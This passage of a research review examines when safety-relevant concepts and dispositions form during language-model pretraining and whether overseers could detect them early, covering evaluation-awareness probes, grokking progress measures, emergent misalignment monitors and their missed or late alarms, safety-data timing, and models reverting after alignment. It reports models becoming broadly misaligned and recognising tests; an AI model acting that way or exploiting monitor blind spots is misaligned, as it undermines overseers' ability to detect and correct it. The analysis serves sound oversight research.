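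I hesitate to call the base model's version a concept of being tested. The ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from sources such as a set of school mathematics problems, so a model could tell them apart by style without any idea that someone is evaluating it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) supports this caution. It tried ten probes on a finished model, and the best had a median AUC of only 0.66 across four benchmarks. Another probe scored 0.93 on one benchmark but did worse than guessing on a different one.

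Testing whether a model knows how reliable it is raises a similar problem with baselines. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) probed Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-12B for signs of this knowledge. The random baseline was about 0.50 for Gemma but 0.69 for Pythia, so an accuracy of 0.7 would be informative for Gemma but almost uninformative for Pythia.

Personality traits are the safety-relevant property most clearly shown to appear early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from checkpoints of OLMo-3 and added them to the activations of the finished assistant. Directions from the first 0.22% of pretraining, which is more than 10 billion of the run's 5 trillion-plus tokens, already changed how strongly the assistant showed the trait. Some of these directions worked well even though they came from checkpoints that were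 not yet fluent. The traits appeared at different times, and those that were common and simple in the training text came first.

This shows that part of the finished model's structure is in place very early, but not that the early checkpoint could use it, since the test was run on the finished assistant. An overseer at 10 billion tokens could not have run this test because that assistant did not exist yet.

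A simpler disposition appeared even earlier. *PolyPythias* found that between steps 100 and 1,000, or about 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, models began to learn grammatical gender agreement and at the same time shifted suddenly towards words for men. The benchmarks for such bias are unreliable, as the paper warns, but the shift comes at or before the point where most readable features begin to form.

The studies of harm and testing compare finished models or stages of post-training, and none tracks its concept across pretraining checkpoints. They also don't show when a model acquires a concept of itself as an AI or of being in training, both of which deceptive alignment requires.

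| Concept | Model | Tool | First readable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, names, topic | Pythia, 14–410 million weights | Probes (*PolyPythias*) | About 2 billion tokens, settled by 21 billion |
| Plural nouns for people | Pythia-1B | Crosscoder (Bayazit and colleagues) | 1 to 4 billion |
| Preceding token | Pythia-6.9B | Crosscoder (Ge and colleagues) | 2 to 10 billion |
| Repeated sequences, wider context | Pythia-6.9B | Crosscoder (Ge and colleagues) | Mostly 21 to 210 billion |
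| School subjects | Pythia-12B | Dictionary from the final checkpoint (Sawmya and colleagues) | About 10 billion, most by 84 billion |
| Truth of the context | Pythia-6.9B | Probe (Ravfogel and colleagues) | About 10 billion |
| Four personality traits | OLMo-3 | Steering the finished assistant (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*) | Somewhat over 10 billion |
| Harmful request | Four model families | Probe (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*) | By the end of pretraining, no earlier date |
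| Test or ordinary use | Olmo-3 | Probe (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*) | By the end of pretraining, no earlier date |

### Why frontier models may keep a different timetable

Results from small models carry over to larger ones to some extent. *PolyPythias* found nearly the same curves at five sizes, and Ge and colleagues saw the same turning point in models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. But these are all Pythia models, trained on the same data with the same batch size. Bayazit and colleagues also studied OLMo-1B, which is about as large as Pythia-1B. Its accuracy on subject–verb agreement levelled off after about 33 billion training tokens, compared with 4 billion for Pythia-1B. Since the timing for basic grammar can differ eightfold between two models of about the same size, timings from Pythia cannot simply be applied to a frontier model.

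It is unclear whether the timing depends on training steps or tokens. The turning point in Pythia comes at step 1,000, after 2 billion tokens, and researchers cannot tell which matters from only one batch size. In a run with 16 million tokens per step, step 1,000 would come after 16 billion tokens. The learning rate may also affect the timing. In *PolyPythias*, representations changed fastest around step 2,000, just as the learning rate finished its initial rise.

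The length of the passages could matter too. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved for a simplified transformer that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the passage length. If the passages were four times as long, it would take sixteen times as long to form. That factor can't be applied directly to a large model, which trains on much more varied text, but it shows that one design choice could greatly change when a concept appears.

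Whether a concept appears at all may also depend on model size. Sawmya and colleagues found fewer than 5% of their concepts active in fully trained Pythia models below 200 million weights and about 95% at 410 million. They had to rotate each small model's activations to match those of the 12-billion model before applying the larger model's dictionary, so some of the jump may come from the method. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also links the concept of being tested to model size, which suggests that small models are a poor place to look for the concept's first appearance.

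For the concepts that matter most here, the biggest difference between Pythia and newer models is probably the training text. The traits that appeared first in OLMo-3 were the ones most common in its training text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which was released in 2020, before people wrote much about chatbots and their safety tests. Recent text contains much more about training and evaluating AI systems, so a model trained on it could form a concept of being tested at a point in its run where Pythia had none.

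## Can a mechanism exist before tests reveal it?

In some small networks, a mechanism forms thousands of training steps before ordinary tests show any sign of it. In the studied cases closest to planning and goals, the internal change and the behaviour appear at about the same time, or researchers disagree about which comes first. If mechanisms form first, a good score on a behavioural test is weak evidence that a network lacks a dangerous mechanism, but checking the network's internals could give an early warning.

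### A circuit that grows while test scores stay flat

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to get new examples right. The best-understood case is a tiny transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, using the full training set at every step, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

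The finished network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a number a and a frequency k, the angle is 2πka ÷ 113, and the network represents its sine and cosine. It combines the angles of a and b using identities such as:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer c:

score of c ≈ weighted sum, over a few frequencies k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

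For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2. With frequency 14 alone, the scores would be much closer, at 1 and 0.71.

To confirm this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. The loss rose considerably when they removed any of the five, and fell by 70% when they removed everything else.

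They then used the five frequencies to build progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed. The restricted loss is a checkpoint's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the new mechanism improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network shifts from memory to the new mechanism.

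| Training steps | Test loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises its training sums and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling as the network discards what it memorised |

The internal change therefore began about 8,000 steps before the behaviour changed. The delay occurs because the memorised solution keeps running alongside the general solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised solution adds noise that hampers the general one on new sums. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, eventually removes the memorised solution because the general one needs smaller weights.

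This is an old result about a very small network, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Weaker weight decay lengthens the delay, and enough training data eliminates it. Language models see mostly new text in pretraining, so a delay caused by memorised examples may be shorter there.

### Progress during a flat loss

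A flat loss can hide progress even when a network never sees the same example twice. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied this with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example might be a list of 50 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them:

answer = x₄ × x₁₉ × x₃₃

The network has to find which three numbers matter, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Finding only two of the numbers doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to leave the answer unchanged or reverse it. A network that multiplies the right two numbers still gets half the answers wrong, as it would by guessing.

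In most of the networks tested, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. If training found a solution by random search, every try would have the same chance of success, so some runs should succeed almost immediately, but none of the million runs did. Runs that shared starting weights but saw different examples also took similar amounts of time, which would be surprising if success depended on a lucky batch.

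Barak and colleagues explain the pattern mathematically. In the networks they analysed, the average gradient is slightly stronger for the inputs that matter than for the others, so training gradually amplifies those inputs. For one idealised network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for almost all the time before training succeeds.

They made this progress visible with a simple measure:

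progress = largest change in any single weight since the start of training

The internal change grew during the flat stretch and looked different when the network trained on noise. Here too, the internal change comes first, by nearly the whole flat stretch. The number of steps in that lead depends on the puzzle and the network. Successful runs on the smaller puzzles, with up to 30 numbers, took at most 100,000 steps.

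### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Sometimes a network has an ability that an ordinary request does not bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen.

With ordinary prompts, the model drew them reliably from about step 8,000 in some of the five runs, but never did in others. Two other methods worked in every run from about step 6,000. One adds the component for "blue" to the internal vector that guides the drawing. The other exaggerates the colour in the request, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). In the runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, the ability therefore existed about 2,000 steps before those prompts revealed it.

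These methods also failed before about step 6,000, so a push towards blue is not enough on its own, which suggests that the methods reveal the ability instead of creating it. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes the request and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, checkpoints from about the same step onward drew small blue circles. It seems these checkpoints could already draw the image but had not yet learned to connect the request to that ability.

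The delay can be much longer with realistic images. In a test on celebrity photographs, intervening on the model's internals could make it produce women wearing hats from about step 500,000, but it still could not produce them from ordinary prompts after 2 million steps.

The internal change in these models was sudden, like the formation of induction heads and unlike the gradual growth of the addition circuit.

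### Planning in a box-pushing game

Planning is closer to what worries researchers about deceptive alignment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for it in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance, so any planning must be learned in training.

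They trained linear probes to predict two things for each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait for five moves before acting, the routes improved, as expected if it was using the time to plan.

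Bush and colleagues then changed these internal routes by adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations. They built levels with a short and a long solution and tried to make the agent choose the long one. At the agent's last layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels when they changed the agent's own path and in 80.6% when they changed a box's path. Random directions of similar size worked in only 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. So the finished agent uses these routes to choose its moves.

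To find when the change happened, the researchers saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. At each checkpoint, they measured how well new probes could read the routes and how many more levels the agent solved when it had extra time to think. The two measures rose together. The researchers did not report that either rose first, but a lead of less than a million moves would be hard to see with checkpoints this far apart.

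The choice of behavioural test probably matters. An agent can solve some levels by habit, so its overall success rate would be a poor sign of planning. Extra thinking time is a more specific test because it helps only an agent that can do something useful with it.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour after narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can compare internal and behavioural changes every few training steps, and what they are studying is much closer to a change of goals than the tasks with addition or coloured circles are. It is not an example of the oversight gap, because the model already has many concepts when this training begins.

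Turner and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model switches sharply from aligned to misaligned during such training. They used a very small adapter, a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, followed their method to look for the same switch in Qwen2.5-14B. The method measures how sharply the adapter changes direction:

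turn at step t = cosine of the angle between (adapter at t − 5 minus adapter at t) and (adapter at t + 5 minus adapter at t)

A value of −1 means the adapter is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed.

Rao and colleagues found a spike near step 200, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers. It did not recur when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. The adapter's direction also swung back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. These findings do not fully refute the earlier result, because Rao and colleagues appear to compare the spike in runs with the smallest adapter to behaviour in runs with larger ones. Still, they leave no dependable figure for how many steps separate the internal change from the behaviour.

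Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, provide better evidence on the order. Before fine-tuning, they found directions in each model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps they measured how far the model's average activation had moved along each direction:

drift along a trait = current average activation · trait direction − starting average activation · trait direction

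A detector was trained on runs from four datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, then tested on three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The detector missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones.

But it gave almost no advance warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 steps, far less than the ten steps between checkpoints.

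This doesn't rule out an earlier internal sign. Nghiem and colleagues trained the detector to match the rate of misaligned answers at the same checkpoint, so it should react at about the same time as the behaviour. A detector trained to predict the rate 30 steps later might find a different sign. But there may not always be time for a warning. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, the drift had already levelled off by step 10.

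In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' activations from before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned the models' answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This suggests that some of the structure related to the uneven results across questions existed before fine-tuning, although a successful prediction does not show that the structure caused them.

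Any measured lead also depends on how sensitive the behavioural test is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a finer test than counting bad answers. It measures how much fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. In three misaligned models, the shift was positive for at least 49 of the 50 answer pairs in the main set, although only 27% to 35% of the answers the models wrote freely were misaligned.

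Such a test could detect a change much earlier. Suppose the chance of a misaligned answer rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Its natural logarithm rises by 2.3, which is easy to measure. But an overseer who samples 400 answers, as Rao and colleagues did at each tested checkpoint, would expect 0.04 misaligned answers before the change and 0.4 after it. Most samples of that size would contain no misaligned answers, whether taken before or after the change.

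### Would an overseer have known where to look?

The main objection to these results is that the researchers had hindsight. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers usually work out the finished mechanism first and then apply a progress measure to earlier checkpoints. This can show that part of a mechanism existed early, but not that an overseer could have found it then.

The objection is strongest for the addition network. At step 5,000, an overseer would have had no reason to suspect that the network was turning numbers into angles. Even an overseer who did suspect it would have faced about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues accept that their measures apply only to this task and could not have predicted when test accuracy would jump.

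They also tracked two quantities that require less hindsight. One was how strongly the network concentrated on a few frequencies, whichever they were. This rose sharply only after step 9,400, when test performance was improving anyway. The other was the total size of the weights, which fell smoothly throughout the 8,000 steps when the circuit was forming. Anyone could have measured that, but they would have learned only that something was changing.

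The measure of progress on parities, the largest change in any weight, has the same weakness. An overseer could calculate it without knowing the answer to the puzzle, and in such a simple network, the weights that grow might reveal which inputs matter. But a weight in a large language model has no obvious meaning, and many weights change during training for harmless reasons.

Hindsight matters less for the image generators. An overseer at step 6,000 could have exaggerated the colour in a request without knowing anything about the finished model. They would still have needed to think of testing for small blue circles, but that is much easier than listing every dangerous ability a language model might have. By contrast, an overseer cannot put part of the finished model into an earlier checkpoint until training ends.

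In the Sokoban study, each checkpoint had its own probes, trained on labels taken from what the agent went on to do. An overseer could have done the same during training. However, Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts because they knew how the game works and because earlier research had found that such agents behave as if they plan. It is much less clear what a plan would look like inside a model that writes text or runs a company's software.

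Past runs can partly answer the objection, because findings from one model may help predict what will happen in the next. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by fixing their trait directions and detector before the new runs began. The detector worked well on new datasets. In a further test on advice about extreme sports, it usually distinguished dangerous training from harmless training on the same questions, even though the harmless runs sometimes caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones.

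But it did not transfer reliably. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it still missed 16.4% after being retrained on labelled runs of that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and retraining did not fix this properly. An overseer who relies on earlier runs therefore needs to know that the new run is similar enough to them, which is hardest to establish when a model is the first of its kind.

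A good theory could also help by making predictions about networks nobody has trained yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory that explains grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. The theory correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution. No comparable theory predicts when a language model will acquire a dangerous goal.

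| Case | What came first | Lead | What an overseer would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Internal change | About 8,000 steps | The finished algorithm and its five frequencies |
| Sparse parity | Internal change | Nearly the whole flat stretch | That growth in a few weights meant progress |
| Small blue circles | Internal change | About 2,000 steps, when ordinary prompts worked at all | Which ability to test for |
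| Sokoban | Neither, as far as reported | None reported, with checkpoints a million moves apart | Which concepts make up a plan |
| Fine-tuning, turn in the adapter | Unsettled | No dependable figure | That a turn meant misalignment |
| Fine-tuning, seven traits | Usually neither | 0.4 steps on average | Labelled results from similar runs |

### Readable before the network uses it

Conversely, a probe can read a concept before the network uses it for anything relevant. For example, some of the models that Ma and Rui tested held readable information at the line break about a coming rhyme but hardly used it. If an overseer finds a concept at step 10,000 and the related behaviour appears at step 30,000, the concept may have been unused in between, or it may have been part of a working mechanism that ordinary tests missed.

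An overseer can test whether the network is using the concept at step 10,000 by removing it from the activations. If the network gets worse at something it could already do, it was using the concept. The excluded loss in the addition experiment is a test of this kind. It rose from about step 1,400, so the network was using the new circuit for sums it had memorised long before the circuit helped with new sums.

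If removing the concept has no effect, the overseer can add or strengthen it instead. In the image generators, this produced a picture that ordinary prompts couldn't, which showed that the models had a working ability they weren't using. If neither intervention has more effect than a random change of the same size, the concept probably does nothing at that checkpoint.

At the Sokoban agent's first layer, the intervention on a box's path worked in 56.2% of levels using the probes' directions and in 31.5% using random directions, so the probes' directions added only about 25 percentage points. An intervention can also have no effect even if the network uses the information, because the network may hold a second copy or the overseer may have changed the wrong layer.

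The interventions in the Sokoban study are evidence about the finished agent. Repeating them at each early checkpoint would show whether the agent had readable routes before they influenced its moves. Even a concept that does not yet affect behavior would be worth recording, because later training would not have to build it from nothing. The image generators that eventually responded to ordinary prompts needed only about 2,000 more training steps to connect the request to an ability they already had.

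## How much does the earliest training decide about the finished model?

Some damage done early in an image network's training is permanent, and a change to the first fifth of pretraining can still show in a finished language model. But developers can produce much the same measured dispositions by changing only the end of pretraining. The main experiments on language models change far more than the first few billion tokens, so it is still unclear how much of the effect arises during the oversight gap itself.

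### Early damage that later training does not repair

The first evidence came from image classifiers. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) asked whether neural networks have critical periods like those of young animals. A kitten that cannot see through one eye early in life may permanently have poor sight in that eye, even if the eye itself later works normally.

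In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise objects in photographs 32 pixels wide. For the first part of training, they blurred every photograph by shrinking it to 8 pixels wide and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp photographs for 160 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the full amount given to a network trained only on sharp photographs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error rate was up to three times the normal rate.

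Achille and colleagues also blurred the training images for 40 epochs at different points in training. Even in this experiment, the network was most sensitive around epoch 30, in the middle of its fastest learning, rather than at the very beginning. Blurring the images late in training had little or no effect.

The kind of change mattered as well. When they turned the early images upside down or shuffled the labels, the network recovered fully once training returned to normal. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring did. Their explanation is that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs have no fine detail.

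If language models behave the same way, a misleading early lesson about the basic structure of text would be harder to undo than one about how to respond to text. A disposition such as refusing harmful requests seems closer to the second kind, so early influence on it would be easier to reverse. This is only an analogy, since classifying small photographs has little in common with acquiring a disposition.

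*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later found critical periods in much simpler systems and showed that they depend on the number of layers in a network and the structure of its data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that earlier studies offered no systematic way to identify the epoch at which a critical period occurs, and proposes one, partly to save computing resources. An overseer relying on those earlier studies would have known that a critical period existed, but not when it ended.

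### When two copies of a run stay together

Another older method tests when the outcome of training stops depending on chance. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image network for some number of steps and made two copies. They finished training both copies on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. Then they mixed the weights of the two finished networks in varying proportions:

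mixed weights = α × weights of copy 1 + (1 − α) × weights of copy 2

Here α runs from 0 to 1. Each mixture is itself a network, so they could measure its error:

instability = highest error of any mixture − average error of the two copies

Suppose both copies misclassify 8% of images. If the worst mixture misclassifies 90%, the instability is 82 percentage points, and the copies have reached separate solutions with bad networks in between. If the worst mixture misclassifies 9%, the instability is 1 point. Frankle and colleagues counted anything below 2 points as stable. Two networks are linearly mode connected when all the networks on the straight line between them are good, as in the second case.

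Mixing copies made before any training produced networks that guessed at random, except with the smallest network. Copies were stable if they were made after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both trained on small photographs. For two networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50.

Copies made later have less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained their findings, Frankle and colleagues gave every pair of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 copies a full-length training run, and the results hardly changed.

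This is good evidence that early training can settle the general region of the solution. However, the copies were trained on the same data, with only its order and random alterations differing. Developers who want to correct a model in post-training give it different data, and the experiment did not test whether that could move a network to another region.

Two networks in the same region may still work differently. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that networks which cannot be linearly connected rely on dissimilar mechanisms. This does not imply that connected networks rely on similar ones, so they could behave differently in situations that the error measure leaves out. A difference in goals might appear only in such situations.

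### Starting safety data early, late or never

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of timing in language models. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each and varied when they added safety data. One model received safety data from the start. Two others began on "safe-only" text, which excludes harmful passages, and received safety data after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained on safe-only text throughout.

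The safety data included conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a refusal, and harmful passages that a language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. In one version of the experiment, Sam and colleagues also inserted a warning tag into harmful text, with a 5% chance at each position, so that the models would learn to predict the tag when text became harmful.

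The tag makes possible a safety-guided search called SafeBeam. The model generates ten continuations of a prompt in parallel, and the search discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the ten most probable ones, without this filter.

Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Training on harmless material like these problems can weaken a model's refusals. In a separate test, a program searched for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, would make a model comply.

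| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Completing harmful text, after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with added attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model that never received safety data was the least safe, so leaving harmful material out of pretraining protected the model less than explaining it did. The safety data did not noticeably reduce general ability. The average score on seven standard benchmarks was 37.2% with safety data from the start of pretraining and 36.1% without it.

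Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on each finished model's activations to separate safe from harmful text. The probes separated them most cleanly with a 0% start, especially when the data included tags. The model whose concept of harm was easiest to read was therefore not the one that behaved most safely under ordinary sampling. A developer who chose a training schedule only to make the overseer's job easier might give up some safety in ordinary use.

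The most useful comparison for judging lasting influence is between the 0% and 20% starts. These models received different data for the first 120 billion tokens, then the same kind of data for the remaining 480 billion, and then the same post-training. They still differed at the end, so some effect of the first fifth of pretraining seems to have lasted through the later training.

There is a complication, which Sam and colleagues acknowledge. A model that starts earlier also sees more safety data. If safety data makes up a constant share of the mixture once it begins, the amounts for the 0%, 20% and 60% starts are in the ratio:

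600 : 480 : 240 = 5 : 4 : 2

They reply that the models with more safety data were not consistently safer, so timing must matter as well as quantity. But a moderate amount of safety data might work best whenever it appears, in which case the 20% start would do best under ordinary sampling even if timing had no effect. To tell the two explanations apart, the experiment would have needed models given equal amounts of safety data at different times.

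It is also unclear how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. The spread that Sam and colleagues report for ordinary sampling appears to come from sampling the same models five times, not pretraining them five times.

One hypothesis proposed for future work is that a model may benefit from learning general language before it receives safety data, because a model that hasn't yet learned basic concepts might pick up only shallow rules. If this is right, the start of pretraining is a poor time to teach safety, but it doesn't follow that the model's later dispositions are already being settled then.

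### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI systems in a model's training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For one model, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned action. These documents, written in forms such as research papers, news articles and film plot summaries, explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

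On questions that matched the scenarios in these documents, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. Some of the 45% may come from guessing, but about half of all guesses would be misaligned, so the model that scored 9% can have guessed on at most 18% of the questions.

Misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. It may still have learned something fairly narrow. Fiction with well-behaved AI characters, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, produced much worse results. Tice and colleagues note that the synthetic documents resemble the test questions more closely, which could be the main reason they worked better.

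To see whether timing mattered, Tice and colleagues also trained models that were given the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage afterwards. The extra stage used 1 billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents. They describe it as the final 1% of base model training, although it is closer to 0.2%. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

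| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training | After, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

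Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect on the model that saw them last, but post-training then removed more of that effect. During post-training, misaligned choices rose by 14.3 percentage points in that model and by only 4.0 points in the model that saw the documents throughout. The smaller rise could mean that what a model learns early is more durable, or it could equally be due to the number of documents, since the model that saw them throughout read about eleven times as many. Misaligned choices rose most, by 18.2 points, in the midtraining model, even though it saw the documents earlier than the model that saw them last.

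The difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is also too small to rely on. The standard errors, which reflect only changes in the wording and order of the questions, are 1.5 and 0.7 points. The difference almost disappears when the prompt asks the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

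They repeated the comparison with models whose other training data contained little discussion of AI. After post-training, these models chose the misaligned action 15.6% of the time with documents throughout, 20.4% with documents in midtraining and 11.9%, the lowest rate, with documents in the final stage. A model can therefore probably acquire most of the measured benefit near the end of pretraining. This is evidence against the idea that the earliest training permanently fixes such dispositions, though it may still influence them.

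Documents about misaligned AI made one finished model worse and another better, depending on when the model saw them or how many it saw. After post-training, a model that never saw them chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time. A model that saw them only in the final stage did so 45.7% of the time, down from 73.5% before post-training. A model that saw them throughout did so 26.9% of the time, down from 50.8%.

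Better post-training might have reduced all these differences. Tice and colleagues used post-training safety examples that dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous information, while their test questions covered topics such as deception and power-seeking. So their results show that dispositions from pretraining can survive post-training aimed at something else. Their synthetic documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

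### Bad data that makes correction easier

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They draw on *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion weights on clean web text and text from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text the same, varied the forum text from 0% to 25% of the data, and trained two models for each mixture.

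As expected, the forum text made the base models more toxic. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained on clean data scored 41.4 and the model trained on data with 10% forum text scored 49.5. Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their activations as they generated text. Strong steering lowered the clean model's score to 19.8 and the other model's to 2.6.

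Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and it harmed the model trained with forum text more. A fairer comparison uses settings at which the two models predict about equally well. With strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8. With medium steering, the forum-text model had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2, so its advantage is smaller but still considerable.

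The benefit of including forum text depended on the method of correction. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10% forum text. After training on worked examples, the two models had almost the same scores, at 39.3 and 37.6.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how the model represents toxicity. A network has more concepts than it has independent directions in its activations, so concepts have to share space. They measure the overlap as follows:

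entanglement of a concept = largest value of |cos(angle between its direction and another concept's direction)|

If the direction for toxicity lies at 30 degrees to the direction for, say, slang, the entanglement is about 0.87, and steering against one also changes the other a lot. At 80 degrees, the entanglement is about 0.17, and a developer can change one with little effect on the other. In very small artificial models, entanglement fell as Li and colleagues added data about a rare feature. In the language models, probes for toxicity were more accurate on average after training with forum text.

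An overseer judging the two runs by their early behaviour would have preferred the less toxic base model, which turned out to be harder to correct. Pretraining affected both how toxic the models were and how well they represented toxicity, and the quality of that representation mattered more than the initial toxicity once correction began.

With more than 10% forum text, toxicity after steering began to rise again, so a moderate amount was best. Li and colleagues varied only the amount of forum text, not the timing, but a similar pattern could explain why Sam and colleagues' intermediate starts did well.

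### Falling back towards pretraining

A small amount of further training can sometimes undo a change that developers made to a model's behaviour in post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 desirable examples, such as safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 undesirable ones. Models that had seen more desirable examples behaved better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower after training on the undesirable examples.

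Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour elasticity. They also compared checkpoints within a single round of fine-tuning and found it easier to train a later checkpoint to answer like an earlier one than the reverse. For Llama2-7B on one set of instructions, the training loss was 0.159 going backwards and 0.202 going forwards.

They explain elasticity by comparing a model to a set of connected springs. When further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier body of data should change in inverse proportion to the size of that data:

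size of the data × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every body of data

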